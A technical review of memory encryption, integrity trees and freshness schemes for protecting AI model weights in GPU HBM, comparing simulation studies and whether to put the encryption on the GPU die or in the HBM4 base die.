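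In *A Note on ARADI and LLAMA*, Avanzi, Dunkelman and Ghosh doubt that ARADI is worth adopting. They estimate that it beats AES by a factor of 1.3 to 3.7 on area multiplied by delay, a rough measure of efficiency, but QARMA, an older cipher, does about as well. Unlike QARMA, ARADI does not accept an address as a direct input, and working around that could double its area or delay. They also object that the NSA published no security analysis. They broke LLAMA, the method proposed for using ARADI, in cases where its starting values vary in length, though they concede that such variation is unlikely in memory encryption.

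CPU designers want these ciphers mainly for their low latency. That matters less for a GPU, which can hide a few nanoseconds of delay, but lower power would be valuable. If a lighter cipher used 2.5 times less energy as well as less area, encryption power for Rubin would fall from 28–127 watts to about 11–51 watts. NVIDIA would have to weigh that saving against customers' trust in AES, which cryptographers have attacked for more than 25 years without finding a practical weakness. Buyers worried about state-level attackers would be especially reluctant to rely on a new cipher.

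### Where the "prohibitive" claim comes from

Jain and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive but did not measure it. Two other papers argue the point in more detail, and both arguments depend on the size of the accelerator or the number of engines.

In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) simulated a GPU and found that encrypting its memory reduced the instructions it completed per clock cycle by 45 to 54 percent when multiplying matrices. Each of the six memory controllers had one 8 GB/s encryption engine. Together the engines could handle 48 GB/s, but the memory delivers at least 160 GB/s, so data queued at the engines. The slowdown came from having too few engines and would disappear, or nearly so, with enough of them.

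Zuo and colleagues rejected more engines as "ruinously costly" on the ground that one usually takes up more than a square millimetre. Their list of examples includes Mathew and colleagues' engine at 1.1 square millimetres, but Mathew and colleagues themselves report 0.052, which is 21 times smaller. The engine ran at 1.1 volts, so Zuo and colleagues may have copied the wrong number. The correction changes the conclusion. About 25 of these engines would have matched 160 GB/s, in 1.3 square millimetres of 45 nm silicon instead of 27. (Other engines on the list really are large, at up to 6.6 square millimetres for 19 GB/s.)

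To save engines, Zuo and colleagues propose leaving the least important weights unencrypted, which cut the loss to between 5 and 7 percent. This would be a poor choice for an owner worried about theft by a state, because it exposes part of the model to save a small amount of silicon.

The more recent paper, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), also calls the hardware for several parallel engines prohibitive, and cites a design with four of them. This is a fair point for the "resource-constrained accelerators" it considers. Lee and colleagues calculated that three pipelined engines with MAC circuits would add about 35 percent to the logic of Eyeriss, a small research chip for image recognition, but the same three engines would be a negligible addition to a B200.

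Using too few or too slow encryption engines can also make a small chip much slower. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, three slower engines supplied about 7 percent of the memory's bandwidth, and the image classifier MobileNetV2 ran almost ten times slower, even after the researchers had optimised the order of the work.

Xuan and colleagues' solution is to run a single AES engine and stretch its output. The engine produces one 16-byte keystream, and the circuit combines it with AES's internal round keys to make several. This saves hardware but may weaken the encryption. If k₁ and k₂ are the round keys used for two parts of a memory block, then

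C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ (k₁ ⊕ k₂)

Unless the round keys change from block to block, the last term is always the same. An attacker could learn it from a block full of zeros, remove it from every other block, and see how the parts of each plaintext differ. Designers of a large GPU don't need to take that risk, because hundreds of complete AES engines fit in a few square millimetres.

### Processors that already encrypt their memory

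Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft, Amazon and Google widely use Intel's and AMD's memory encryption in their clouds. IBM advertises memory encryption without a loss of performance on its Power10 server processor. These products show that inline encryption works at scale, but at much lower bandwidth than that of a B200's memory. Eight channels of DDR4 memory deliver at most about 200 GB/s, which seven pipelined engines could handle, while a B200 has 40 times as much bandwidth.

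Intel's Xeon Max, a server CPU with HBM in its package, would be a closer comparison. It belongs to a processor family that supports memory encryption. If that encryption covers the HBM, anyone with such a server could directly measure its effect on performance at more than 1 TB/s by timing the same program with encryption on and off.

The best existing evidence is the RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA already sells and which encrypts 1.6 TB/s of memory traffic. The method used for the other GPUs gives an estimate of 2 to 11 watts for AES-256 at that bandwidth, on a card that can use 600 watts, though NVIDIA may have picked a lighter cipher. Per square millimetre, the B200 would need a little over twice as much encryption hardware as the RTX PRO 6000, because it has five times the bandwidth and about twice the silicon. Rubin would need five to six times as much as the RTX PRO 6000.

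## Simulation studies: counters and integrity checks for GPU memory

Encryption alone should slow a GPU only slightly. Detecting altered or outdated data takes extra reads and writes, which use memory bandwidth the model needs. The evidence on how much this slows a GPU comes from simulators, programs that imitate a GPU one clock cycle at a time. When researchers gave a simulated GPU the full memory protection of a CPU, programs took two to three times as long on average. Later designs cut the average performance loss to between 3 and 17 percent. Protecting model weights should slow a GPU less than protecting most other data, because a GPU writes the weights once and then reads them in a predictable order.

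### A protected read and a protected write

A GPU's main cache holds data in lines of 128 bytes and can fetch each line in four 32-byte sectors. With counter-mode encryption and full protection, every line has a counter and a MAC in memory, and an integrity tree covers the counters. Small caches in the memory controller keep recently used counters, MACs and tree nodes on the die. When the GPU needs a weight that is not in its caches, the controller goes through five steps:

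1. It requests the ciphertext from memory.
2. It looks for the line's counter in the counter cache. If the counter is not there, the controller reads a block of counters from memory.
3. It checks that a counter block it has just read is current. It calculates a hash of the block and compares it with the hash in the tree node above. If that node is not on the die either, the controller reads it from memory and checks it against the next node up. It stops at a node it has already verified, or at the root, which never leaves the die.
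4. It calculates the keystream from the address and the counter, and decrypts the data.
5. It finds the line's MAC, in the MAC cache or in memory, and compares it with one it calculates from the ciphertext, the address and the counter.

A read causes no extra traffic if the counter and MAC are already on the die. Otherwise, it may have to fetch a counter block, a MAC and several tree nodes.

A write starts when a changed line leaves the cache. The controller finds and verifies the counter as before, adds one to it, encrypts the line with the new keystream and calculates a new MAC. It may first have to read the block that contains the old MAC, because that block also holds the MACs of 15 other lines. The new counter invalidates the hash in the tree node above. Updating every node up to the root at each write would be slow, so the controller usually waits until the counter block leaves the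 counter cache and then updates only the node directly above.

The tree doesn't have to cover the data or the MACs because each MAC depends on the counter. If an attacker restores an old line and its old MAC, the check fails because the controller uses the current counter. If the attacker also restores the old counter, the hash of the counter block no longer matches the tree. AES-XTS has no counters, so its tree has to cover the MACs, which take up eight times as much memory as counters do.

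### Split counters and overflow

The counters can take up a lot of memory. According to *MGX* (2020), a design for protecting the memory of AI accelerators, Intel's original SGX stored a 56-bit counter for every 64 bytes of data, which added 11 percent to both storage and bandwidth.

Split counters are much smaller. A block of 128 lines shares one 128-bit major counter, and each line has its own 7-bit minor counter. Together they take 128 + 128 × 7 = 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, for 16 KB of data. For each line, the encryption concatenates the major and minor counters into one number.

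A 7-bit minor counter overflows after 127. Suppose the major counter is 5 and one line's minor counter is at 127. The next write to that line raises the major counter to 6 and resets all 128 minor counters to zero. The other 127 lines still hold data encrypted under major counter 5, so the controller has to read, decrypt, re-encrypt and write back the whole 16 KB. If a program keeps writing to a single line, re-encryption adds an average of about two transfers per write. If it writes to all the lines equally often, overflow happens once in about 16,000 writes and adds less than 2 percent to memory traffic. Training resembles the second case because it updates each weight about once per step.

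### Storage for a 288 GB GPU

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM. An 8-byte MAC for each 128-byte line would take 6.25 percent of that, or 18 GB. A 128-byte counter block for every 16 KB would take another 0.78 percent, or 2.25 GB.

Suppose each hash in the tree is 8 bytes long and each node holds 16 hashes, which fill 128 bytes. If a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes, the GPU has 18,874,368 counter blocks. Each level of the tree has a sixteenth as many nodes as the level below, rounded up.

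| Level | Number of blocks or nodes |
|---|---|
| Counter blocks | 18,874,368 |
| 1 | 1,179,648 |
| 2 | 73,728 |
| 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 | 288 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 2 |
| Root | 1 |

That makes eight levels including the counter blocks. The tree nodes take only 0.15 GB, so the total is 20.4 GB, or 7.1 percent of the memory.

The traffic depends on the order of the reads. A program that jumps around in memory might read a 32-byte sector when none of its metadata (counters, MACs and tree nodes) is on the die. The controller would then fetch 928 bytes to verify 32 bytes of data, made up of a 128-byte counter block, a 32-byte sector of MACs and six tree nodes. This worst case should be rare, because the tree's upper levels are small enough to stay in a cache. A designer could also store the hashes of the 4,608 level-3 nodes permanently on the die, which would take 37 KB and leave at most three nodes to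 fetch.

A program that reads memory in order uses every counter and MAC in a block before it moves to the next, so metadata adds about 7.1 percent to its traffic, the same share it adds to storage. On Rubin, that would still be about 1.3 TB/s of metadata.

### CPU protection on a simulated GPU

In *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (2021), Yuan, Yudha and colleagues simulated an NVIDIA Volta GPU with 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth in GPGPU-Sim. They protected 4 GB of memory and ran 14 standard test programs, including graph searches and fluid simulations, for 4 million clock cycles each. With counters, MACs and an integrity tree, the GPU completed 66 percent fewer instructions per clock cycle on average, so the programs would take almost three times as long.

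The slowdown came mostly from metadata traffic, not slow cryptography. Setting the delay of encryption and MAC calculations to zero hardly improved performance, while ideal caches that always held the right metadata brought it close to that of an unprotected GPU. In three programs that used little bandwidth, metadata made up 63 to 75 percent of memory traffic but caused almost no slowdown, because the memory had bandwidth to spare. Even with 6 MB of metadata caches, as much as the GPU's entire main cache, the average performance loss was still 46 percent.

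Yuan and colleagues also added the protections one at a time. By "direct encryption" they mean a method without counters, such as AES-XTS.

| Protection | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Direct encryption | 1.3% |
| Direct encryption and MACs | 43% |
| Direct encryption, MACs and a tree | 72% |
| Counter mode | 33% |
| Counter mode and a tree | 44% |
| Counter mode, MACs and a tree | 63% |

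The first row is based on an assumed encryption delay of 40 clock cycles per read. With a delay of 160 cycles, the loss was 5.9 percent. Counter mode avoids this delay but did worse because its counters add traffic. Zuo and colleagues also found counter mode no faster than direct encryption on a GPU. Jain and colleagues' description of encrypted HBM as prohibitive fits the rows with MACs and trees much better than the row for encryption alone.

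The simulated GPU could use data before the integrity checks had finished, and it raised an error afterwards if a check failed. This keeps the GPU fast, but a corrupted page table could do harm before the error is raised. Rowhammer attacks on GDDR6 showed the same problem with late error reports.

### Sharing counters that have the same value

*Common Counters*, by Na, Lee and colleagues, uses the fact that GPU programs often write every line in a large area of memory the same number of times. For instance, data copied from the CPU and never changed have a counter of 1 in every line. After each copy and each program run, the design scans the counters and records which 128 KB segments have a single value throughout. It keeps up to 15 such values on the die, along with a map that assigns each segment one of them or none. The map needs 4 KB for each gigabyte, so a 288 GB GPU would need about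 1.2 MB. If the map assigns a segment a value, the controller reads neither counters nor tree nodes for that segment.

In simulations of a Pascal GPU with GDDR5X memory running 28 programs, ordinary split counters reduced performance by 20.7 percent and common counters by 2.9 percent. Both figures assume that MACs arrive with the data in the memory's error-correction chip, adding no overhead. When the GPU had to fetch MACs separately, the loss with common counters was 13.9 percent.

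That assumption does not suit the modelled GPU. Yuan, Awad and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs* that GDDR memory has no separate error-correction chip and stores its check bits among ordinary data. The 13.9 percent figure is therefore more realistic for such a GPU. The assumption might suit HBM better if its check bits arrive alongside the data, but the MACs would then take space that error correction needs.

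The researchers also traced real applications on physical GPUs. Across seven of them, including two image classifiers and the training of a text generator, about 60 percent of 32 KB chunks had uniform counters, but only 29 percent of 2 MB chunks did. In the image classifiers, most of the uniform chunks held data that the GPU only read.

### Separate counters for each memory partition

A GPU divides its memory into partitions, each with its own controller, and spreads neighbouring data across them to balance the load. In the Volta model, each 256-byte piece goes to one of 32 partitions. One counter block covers 16 KB of neighbouring addresses, so all 32 controllers need it, and each fetches its own copy.

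*PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) removed the duplication by numbering the lines separately within each partition, so that each partition has its own counters and its own tree with a root on the die. It also gave each 32-byte sector of the counter block its own major counter, so an overflow affects 32 lines instead of 128. Across 16 programs, the average loss fell from 59 to 17 percent. With counters but no MACs or tree, it fell from 30 to 5 percent.

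This duplication may also explain why later researchers could not reproduce the low overhead of common counters. In simulation, Yuan, Awad and colleagues measured an average loss of 49 percent for that design when it used ordinary physical addresses. They chose programs that use memory heavily, which accounts for some of the difference. Na and colleagues also appear to have modelled a single counter cache for the whole GPU, which avoids the duplication. The 2.9 percent figure is therefore best treated as a result for a simplified GPU.

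PSSM's 17 percent loss depends on using a 32-bit MAC per line. With the usual 64 bits, the loss was 19 percent. Yuan, Awad and colleagues consider 32 bits too weak and ask for at least 50, because two lines among millions would probably share a MAC by chance. PSSM's inventors answer that the GPU reboots after a failed check, so an attacker gets one guess at a time. If a reboot took a minute, guessing a 32-bit MAC would take about 8,000 years on average. Guessing one of the 16-bit MACs that the 2021 analysis used for each sector would take only about 45 days. A GPU that just logged the error and continued would therefore need longer MACs.

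### Read-only data and larger MACs

An attacker can put back old data only if an older version exists. Yuan, Awad and colleagues therefore leave read-only data out of the tree and encrypt all of it with one shared counter kept on the die. If the program later writes to a read-only region, the GPU copies the shared counter into that region's ordinary counters and adds the region to the tree.

The shared counter has to increase whenever the host loads new data into a region it has used before. Otherwise an attacker could restore the previous contents, which would still have a valid MAC. An attacker could also make the memory discard writes, as the DDRop interposer does on servers, so that new model weights never replace the old data. If the shared counter increased at every load, the old data would fail the MAC check.

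The design also uses one MAC for 4 KB of data that a program reads in order, instead of 32. Small circuits on the die predict which regions are read-only and which a program reads in order. A wrong prediction adds delay but does not weaken the protection.

The simulated GPU was a Turing model with 336 GB/s of bandwidth. Across 15 memory-heavy programs, the average performance loss fell from 54 percent to 8 percent, and metadata traffic fell from 189 percent of ordinary traffic to 6 percent. The most encouraging result for AI was the physics program fdtd2d, whose metadata traffic was 0.8 percent. More than 99 percent of its memory accesses were to read-only data, and more than 99 percent were sequential, much like reads of a language model's weights during text generation.

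The researchers did not intend the design for HBM, which they regarded as safe inside the package. Na and colleagues also modelled GDDR memory rather than HBM. Abdullah, Zhou and Awad argue instead in *Plutus* that a GPU maker should not have to trust the memory stacks in its GPUs, because they often come from another company.

### Checking data without a MAC

Abdullah and colleagues avoid fetching many of the MACs altogether. They encrypt with AES-XTS, under which tampering turns a whole 16-byte block into random bits, and include a counter in the mask. The controller keeps a list of 256 values that it saw recently, each 32 bits long, and compares the first 28 bits of each value in the block with the list. A random value matches with a probability of

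256 / 2²⁸ = 1 / 2²⁰

Plutus accepts the block if at least three of its four values match. Random bits would pass this test with a probability of about 4 × (1/2²⁰)³, or 1 in 2⁵⁸, which is lower than the chance of guessing a 56-bit MAC. If fewer than three values match, the controller fetches the MAC as usual.

Plutus also uses 3-bit counters for lines that the GPU rarely writes, and it fetches metadata in blocks of 32 bytes instead of 128. The smaller blocks improved performance the most, by 10.6 percent on average, while the value check added 4.9 percent.

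Plutus's overall gain over PSSM is hard to judge. The Plutus paper's abstract reports 16.9 percent, but its conclusion reports 11.7 percent. The paper also compares Plutus with a version of PSSM that stores a 64-bit MAC for every 32-byte sector. PSSM's designers had found that this arrangement reduced performance by 42 percent, and they preferred one MAC per line.

The value check would probably provide little benefit for language-model weights. It works when the same numbers recur often, as zeros do in many scientific programs. A 32-bit value would hold two 16-bit weights, and few pairs of trained weights would match one of 256 recent values.

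*Unified Memory Protection with Multi-granular MAC and Integrity Tree for Heterogeneous Processors* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) extends adjustable MACs to small edge-device chips that combine a CPU, a GPU and an AI processor. Varying the size of the memory area that each MAC and tree entry covers, together with earlier methods of shortening the tree, cut execution time by 21 percent compared with a fixed size.

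### Counters from a neural network's schedule

A neural network runs its operations in a fixed order, so an accelerator can often calculate a counter instead of storing it. *MGX* takes this approach, as does TNPU, a related design that generates all its counters on the chip, according to *SeDA* (2025).

Suppose an accelerator is starting its 1,203rd run of a network. Each layer writes its results to memory once, and the next layer reads them. The accelerator can use 1,203 as the counter for all of these results and the number of the current model load as the counter for all the weights. If an attacker replaces the results with those from run 1,202, their MACs fail because the accelerator checks them with 1,203. The accelerator needs no counters in memory and no integrity tree, since the current run number never leaves the chip.

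That leaves the traffic for MACs, which Xuan and colleagues describe as the main overhead earlier designs left unsolved. Their design and *SeDA* both combine the MACs of many blocks into a single MAC for a layer or a whole model. A single MAC for the whole model fits on the chip, so it causes no memory traffic.

Combining MACs carelessly creates a new weakness. The exclusive-or operation gives the same result in any order:

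MAC₁ ⊕ MAC₂ = MAC₂ ⊕ MAC₁

This is convenient for a processor that reads blocks in a varying order. But if a block's MAC does not depend on the block's position, an attacker can swap two blocks of weights without changing the layer's MAC. Including the address in each block's MAC prevents the swap.

A MAC that covers more data also takes longer to check, because the processor must read all of that data. *TensorTEE* (2024), a design for CPUs and AI processors that work together, identifies this delay as a cause of stalls in the AI processor. A single MAC for all of Rubin's memory would take at least 15 milliseconds to check. A GPU could use the weights before the check finishes, since altered weights spoil the output but do not easily lead the GPU to reveal the model. It should not run programs or follow page tables before checking them. Models that use only a few experts for each token would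 need a separate MAC for each expert. Otherwise, the GPU would have to read experts it did not need.

### Weights, training and the attention cache

Weights in inference are the easiest case. The GPU writes them once, when the model loads, so one counter on the die can cover all of them. The GPU also reads them in long sequences, which suits MACs that each cover a large block of data.

Training changes every weight, but on a schedule. If the GPU updates each weight once per step, the step number can serve as the counter. Gradients are harder because the GPU may add to them several times before an update, and the software may change how many times. If several GPUs share the weights and exchange updates, they also have to agree on the counters.

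The attention cache is harder to protect because its use of memory does not follow a fixed schedule. It stores a language model's results for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recalculate them. The cache grows with every token, conversations differ in length, and the software reuses the memory of a finished conversation for a new one.

A possible solution is to give each page of the attention cache a new number whenever the software reassigns it. Within one conversation, the GPU mostly adds data to a page rather than overwriting it, so that number could serve as the counter for every full line. For 100 GB of cache in 64 KB pages, a table of 4-byte numbers would take about 6.5 MB, which could fit on the die of a large GPU. Lines that the GPU fills in several small writes would need extra care to avoid reusing a counter for different data. None of the GPU simulations described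 above tested such an arrangement.

### Limits of the simulations

The simulated GPUs are far smaller than current ones. Rubin has 22 times the memory bandwidth of the Volta model and 57 times that of the Turing model. The three simulations by Yuan and various colleagues and the Plutus simulation protected 4 GB of memory, 1/72 of Rubin's capacity. A larger memory makes the tree only two levels taller, and it also has room for more partitions and larger metadata caches, so it is unclear whether the percentages would rise or fall.

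The choice of programs matters more. The test suites consist mostly of scientific calculations, image processing and graph searches, and none of the four main GPU designs was simulated with a large language model. Some of these programs access memory in a far more scattered order than text generation does, so their average performance loss probably overstates the loss for reading weights. It could understate the loss for the attention cache, because the programs do not use memory in a similar way.

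The simulations also cover very short periods. Four million clock cycles on the Volta model last 3.5 milliseconds. Rubin takes about 15 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, as it might for a single token of a very large model. A 3.5-millisecond simulation could show how the GPU reads one part of a model, but not how the attention cache changes during a conversation.

### Encryption alone, MACs or full freshness

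The table compares a designer's options for 288 GB of memory. The traffic figures are estimates for reading weights in order, and the last column assumes an attacker who can read and alter everything outside the GPU die.

| Protection | Extra memory | Extra traffic | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-XTS alone | None | None | Scramble data, put back old data, see repeated values |
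| AES-XTS with a MAC per 128 bytes | 18 GB | 6.3% | Put back old data, see repeated values |
| AES-XTS with a MAC per 4 KB | 0.6 GB | 0.2% | Put back old data, see repeated values |
| Counter mode, a MAC per 128 bytes and a tree | 20.4 GB | 7.1% | Crash the GPU, watch addresses |

AES-XTS alone is enough to keep weights secret from someone who only reads the memory. The main reason to add MACs and freshness checks is to protect page tables and programs, since DDRop showed on servers that old data in a page table can be enough for an attack.

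Counters can also hide repeated values. *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* (Peters, Alich and colleagues, 2026) studies them as a remedy for the leaks in AMD's memory encryption.

*SecDDR* (2022), a design for server memory, guarantees freshness without a tree by protecting the connection to the memory. With counter-mode encryption, it ran 9.6 percent faster on average than a system with a tree, and its speed was within 3 percent of a system with encryption alone. An HBM version would need new circuits in the memory stack, and the owner would have to trust the stack's manufacturer.

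The simulations suggest that a GPU should protect different parts of its memory differently. A designer could use counters, small MACs and a tree for 4 GB of page tables, programs and settings. The remaining 284 GB could use one MAC per 4 KB with a shared counter. The metadata would take about 0.8 GB, or 0.3 percent of the memory, and reading weights would need only 0.2 percent more traffic. The attention cache would also need page numbers or a larger tree.

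In this mixed design, the record of each region's protection type must stay on the die or in the part of memory that the tree covers. When a program tries to change data marked as read-only, the GPU must either move the region to full protection or block the write. Otherwise, it could encrypt different data with the same counter.

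## Design analysis: encrypting in the GPU or in the HBM4 base die

A designer could put HBM encryption circuits on the GPU die or in the base die of each memory stack. Earlier base dies had little room for such logic, but those of HBM4 could hold encryption engines. The GPU die is still the better place for keeping weights secret, because encrypting there protects the wires on the silicon interposer as well as the DRAM, and the memory maker never handles a key. A small amount of security logic in the base die could separately guarantee freshness without an integrity tree. No memory maker appears to have announced a base die with encryption engines or this freshness logic.

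### What changed with HBM4

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, doubled the interface width in its HBM4 standard, JESD270-4. According to the announcement on Business Wire, a stack has 2,048 data wires that each carry up to 8 gigabits per second, or about 2 TB/s in total. It also has 32 independent channels instead of 16, with two pseudo-channels each. NVIDIA's Rubin already exceeds the standard's speed. Its eight stacks provide 19.2 TB/s, which is 2.4 TB/s per stack, or 9.4 gigabits per second on each wire.

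The more important change for encryption is that Samsung and SK hynix switched to logic processes, the kind used for processors, to make their HBM4 base dies. Memory makers built the base dies of HBM3E, the previous generation, on their own DRAM production lines, whose transistors are slower and less efficient. The market research firm TrendForce describes those older dies as simple pass-throughs for signals. It reported that Samsung and SK hynix switched to reduce heat and signal delay, while Micron planned to wait until HBM4E, the next version, because of the expense.

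| Maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Its own 4 nm logic process | Its own 4 nm process, with 2 nm planned for custom versions |
| SK hynix | A TSMC logic process | TSMC, with 3 nm under consideration |
| Micron | Its own DRAM process | TSMC, for standard and custom versions |

SK hynix chose TSMC for HBM4, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration*. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) covers Samsung's and SK hynix's plans for HBM4E. TSMC offers 12 nm-class and 5 nm-class processes for HBM4 base dies and a 3 nm-class process for custom HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*.

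Large customers can also order a custom base die. According to ServeTheHome's report on a Samsung presentation, a standard base die handles only basic data and test functions, while a custom one is more like a processor with the same DRAM layers on top. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) discusses plans for custom HBM at NVIDIA, AMD and OpenAI, and the option of moving the memory controller off the processor. TrendForce reports that TSMC's custom HBM4E design puts the memory controllers in the base die.

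Server CPUs encrypt memory in the memory controller, and a GPU designer might copy that arrangement. If the controller moved to the HBM4 base die, the encryption engine would move with it, and data would cross the silicon interposer unencrypted. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the engine on the GPU die, separate from the controller.

### Following a read through each design

Suppose again that the weight 0.25 is stored at some address in HBM. If the GPU die does the encryption, the weight is in plaintext only inside that die. The DRAM layer holds ciphertext, which travels down the stack, through the base die and across the silicon interposer. The GPU decrypts it just before putting 0.25 in its cache.

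If the base die does the encryption, the DRAM layer also holds ciphertext, but the base die decrypts it and sends 0.25 across the silicon interposer in plaintext. This protects against someone who freezes the stack or cuts into its upper layers. It does not protect the wires that Deric and colleagues found easier to read with a laser than the circuits inside the dies. *Sealer* (2022) notes that AIM, an older proposal for an encryption engine inside the memory of mobile devices, similarly does not protect data from attacks on the bus.

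The designer can close this gap by encrypting the link separately. The base die decrypts the weight with its storage key and encrypts it again with a link key, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. That takes three cryptographic operations instead of one. The earlier estimate for AES-256 was that encryption on Rubin's GPU die would draw 28 to 127 watts. Tripling the work would raise this to 84 to 381 watts, two-thirds of it inside the memory stacks.

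| | Engine on the GPU die | Engine in the base die | Engine in the base die, encrypted link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading DRAM after power-off | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Probing the silicon interposer | Stops it | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| A tampered base die that copies weights | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Old data put back on the silicon interposer | Needs added freshness protection | Does not stop it | Stops it if the link detects replay |
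| Silicon area and heat | GPU die | Memory stacks | Both |
| Where the keys are | GPU die | Base die | Both |
| Who must be trusted | GPU designer and its foundry | Also the memory maker and the base die's foundry | Also the memory maker and the base die's foundry |

The first row assumes that the keys are lost when the power goes off. None of the three designs stops an attack on plaintext inside the GPU die.

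The case for encrypting in the GPU die may become stronger as packages change. JEDEC is close to finishing SPHBM4, a standard that puts the DRAM dies of HBM4 on a new base die with fewer connections. Business Wire reports that manufacturers can mount this memory on an ordinary organic substrate, the circuit board inside a package. Wires on organic substrates are generally coarser than those on silicon, so an attacker who opened such a package could probably reach them more easily. Encryption in the GPU die would protect the data on those wires without any change to the memory.

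The one real disadvantage of encrypting in the GPU is that the base die cannot do arithmetic on data it cannot read. Some companies want custom memory to perform part of a model's calculations so that less data has to move to the processor. *YAVIN* (2026) describes processor-side encryption as a significant complication for such designs, and existing proposals address it by adding trusted logic to the memory. In *PIM-Enclave* (2021), for example, the host sends the memory's processor the key that decrypts the data. A GPU designer could limit what this exposes by using two keys. The base die would get the key for data it has to process, such as the attention cache, while the key for the weights would never leave the GPU.

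### Who holds the keys

With encryption on the GPU die, the GPU generates a random key each time it starts and never shares it. In any design where the GPU and the base die share a key, they must authenticate each other, or an impostor could replace one of them.

*SecDDR* describes a key-exchange procedure for server memory that would also suit HBM. The memory maker puts a private identity key in each security chip and issues a certificate for it. At power-on, the processor and the memory agree on a new shared key, and the memory signs its messages with the identity key. The processor checks the signature and the certificate, agrees with the memory on a starting value for a counter, and overwrites the memory with zeros. A Rubin GPU would do this with each of its eight stacks.

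The memory maker would therefore issue identity keys, as NVIDIA does, with the same risks. A state could try to extract a key from the base die of a purchased stack, or order a company in its jurisdiction to hand over its signing key. It could then build a fake stack that passed the GPU's check, though it would have to get the stack into the package during assembly. If the design relies on the base die to decrypt data, the fake stack would receive the weights in plaintext. It would receive only ciphertext if the GPU first encrypts the weights with its own key and uses the shared key just to guarantee freshness.

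The number of extra companies to trust also depends on the memory supplier. According to TrendForce, NVIDIA sets the requirements for its HBM, SK hynix stacks the memory, and TSMC makes the base die and handles packaging. TSMC also makes NVIDIA's GPU dies, so this arrangement adds SK hynix but no new foundry. Samsung makes both the memory and its HBM4 base die, so one new company must be trusted for both.

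### Freshness without an integrity tree

The alternative to an integrity tree is to trust the base die and protect the traffic between it and the GPU die. An attacker who cannot reach beyond the base die then cannot replay old data undetected.

*InvisiMem* (Aga and Narayanasamy, 2017) applies this idea to stacked memory with its own logic layer. The processor and the logic layer exchange encrypted packets, each with a MAC that depends on a counter. A recorded packet fails the check if it is replayed, because the counter has changed. Encryption also hides the addresses. All packets are the same size, and the two sides keep sending dummy packets when they have no data to transfer, so timing does not reveal when the program uses memory. This would prevent an observer from working out a user's prompt from the rows that a language model looks up.

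ObfusMem, developed at about the same time, also encrypts addresses and commands between the processor and trusted logic in the memory. According to *SecDDR*, it still relies on an integrity tree to detect altered data, so it hides addresses but does not avoid the tree's memory traffic.

InvisiMem does not fit standard HBM. It was designed for the Hybrid Memory Cube, a discontinued type of stacked memory that communicated in packets, whereas HBM has an interface based on ordinary DDR memory, as EEJournal (2017) explains. SecDDR keeps the DDR interface and encrypts only the MACs. The processor calculates a MAC from the data and address as usual, then combines it with a pad, a random-looking number that both sides calculate from their shared key and a transaction counter:

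encrypted MAC = MAC ⊕ pad

The memory removes the pad and stores the MAC with the data. On a read, it adds a new pad, and the processor removes it and checks the MAC. Shortened to four bits, the exchange might look like this:

| Event | MAC | Pad | On the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU reads "debugging allowed" at transaction 8 | 1010 | 0110 | 1100 |
| The attacker replays the reading at transaction 12 | Appears to be 1111 | 0011 | 1100 |

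At transaction 12, the processor removes the current pad and gets 1111. The old data still has a MAC of 1010, so the check fails.

An attacker could instead stop new data from reaching the memory, as the DDRop interposer does on servers. If a write is discarded, the processor has counted a transaction that the memory has not, so every later read fails and SecDDR detects the attack. Changing the write into a read would keep the counts equal, so SecDDR uses odd numbers for writes and even numbers for reads. To catch a write sent to the wrong address, the processor adds an encrypted check code that covers the address, and the memory verifies it before storing anything.

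HBM would suit this method well because all the data passes through one base die, which could check a whole block. On a server module, each block is spread over many chips, so no single chip can check all of it. The method would also add little encryption, since an 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte block needs half an AES block of pad, compared with four AES blocks to encrypt the data. For Rubin, the extra encryption would use 0.4 to 2 watts in each stack, if the base die uses a process as efficient as the GPU's. Hiding addresses as well would be easier in a custom base die that contains the memory controller, because the GPU could then send it requests as packets. TechPowerUp describes custom base dies connected to the processor through UCIe, a standard for links between dies.

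### What the simulations found

All the published performance figures come from simulated CPUs with conventional or Hybrid Memory Cube memory. None of them covers HBM on a GPU.

| Design | Average result |
|---|---|
| InvisiMem, on a 32-core server | 29% overhead |
| Encryption and MACs without freshness, on the same server | 18% overhead |
| InvisiMem adapted to DDR4, on a 4-core system | 7.2% overhead compared with SecDDR |
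| SecDDR with AES-XTS, on the same 4-core system | Under 1% slower than AES-XTS alone |
| ObfusMem | 10.9% overhead |

The first two rows come from *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024), which found that InvisiMem roughly doubled the time to read memory. InvisiMem's dummy packets and equal-sized messages use bandwidth, and a GPU generating text has little to spare. The adapted version in *SecDDR* looks much better because the simulation counted only the delay of calculating MACs and a lower memory speed. The speed was lower because server modules would need a central buffer chip. HBM would not need one, and without it the overhead was 2.9 percent.

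SecDDR with AES-XTS ran 18.8 percent faster than a system with counter-mode encryption and an integrity tree. Part of this gain comes from omitting encryption counters, but without them an observer could again see when a value repeats. The simulated system had one memory channel with 25.6 GB/s of bandwidth, and Rubin has 750 times that bandwidth. The result also assumes that the MACs fit in the memory's error-correction bits and so need no extra bandwidth.

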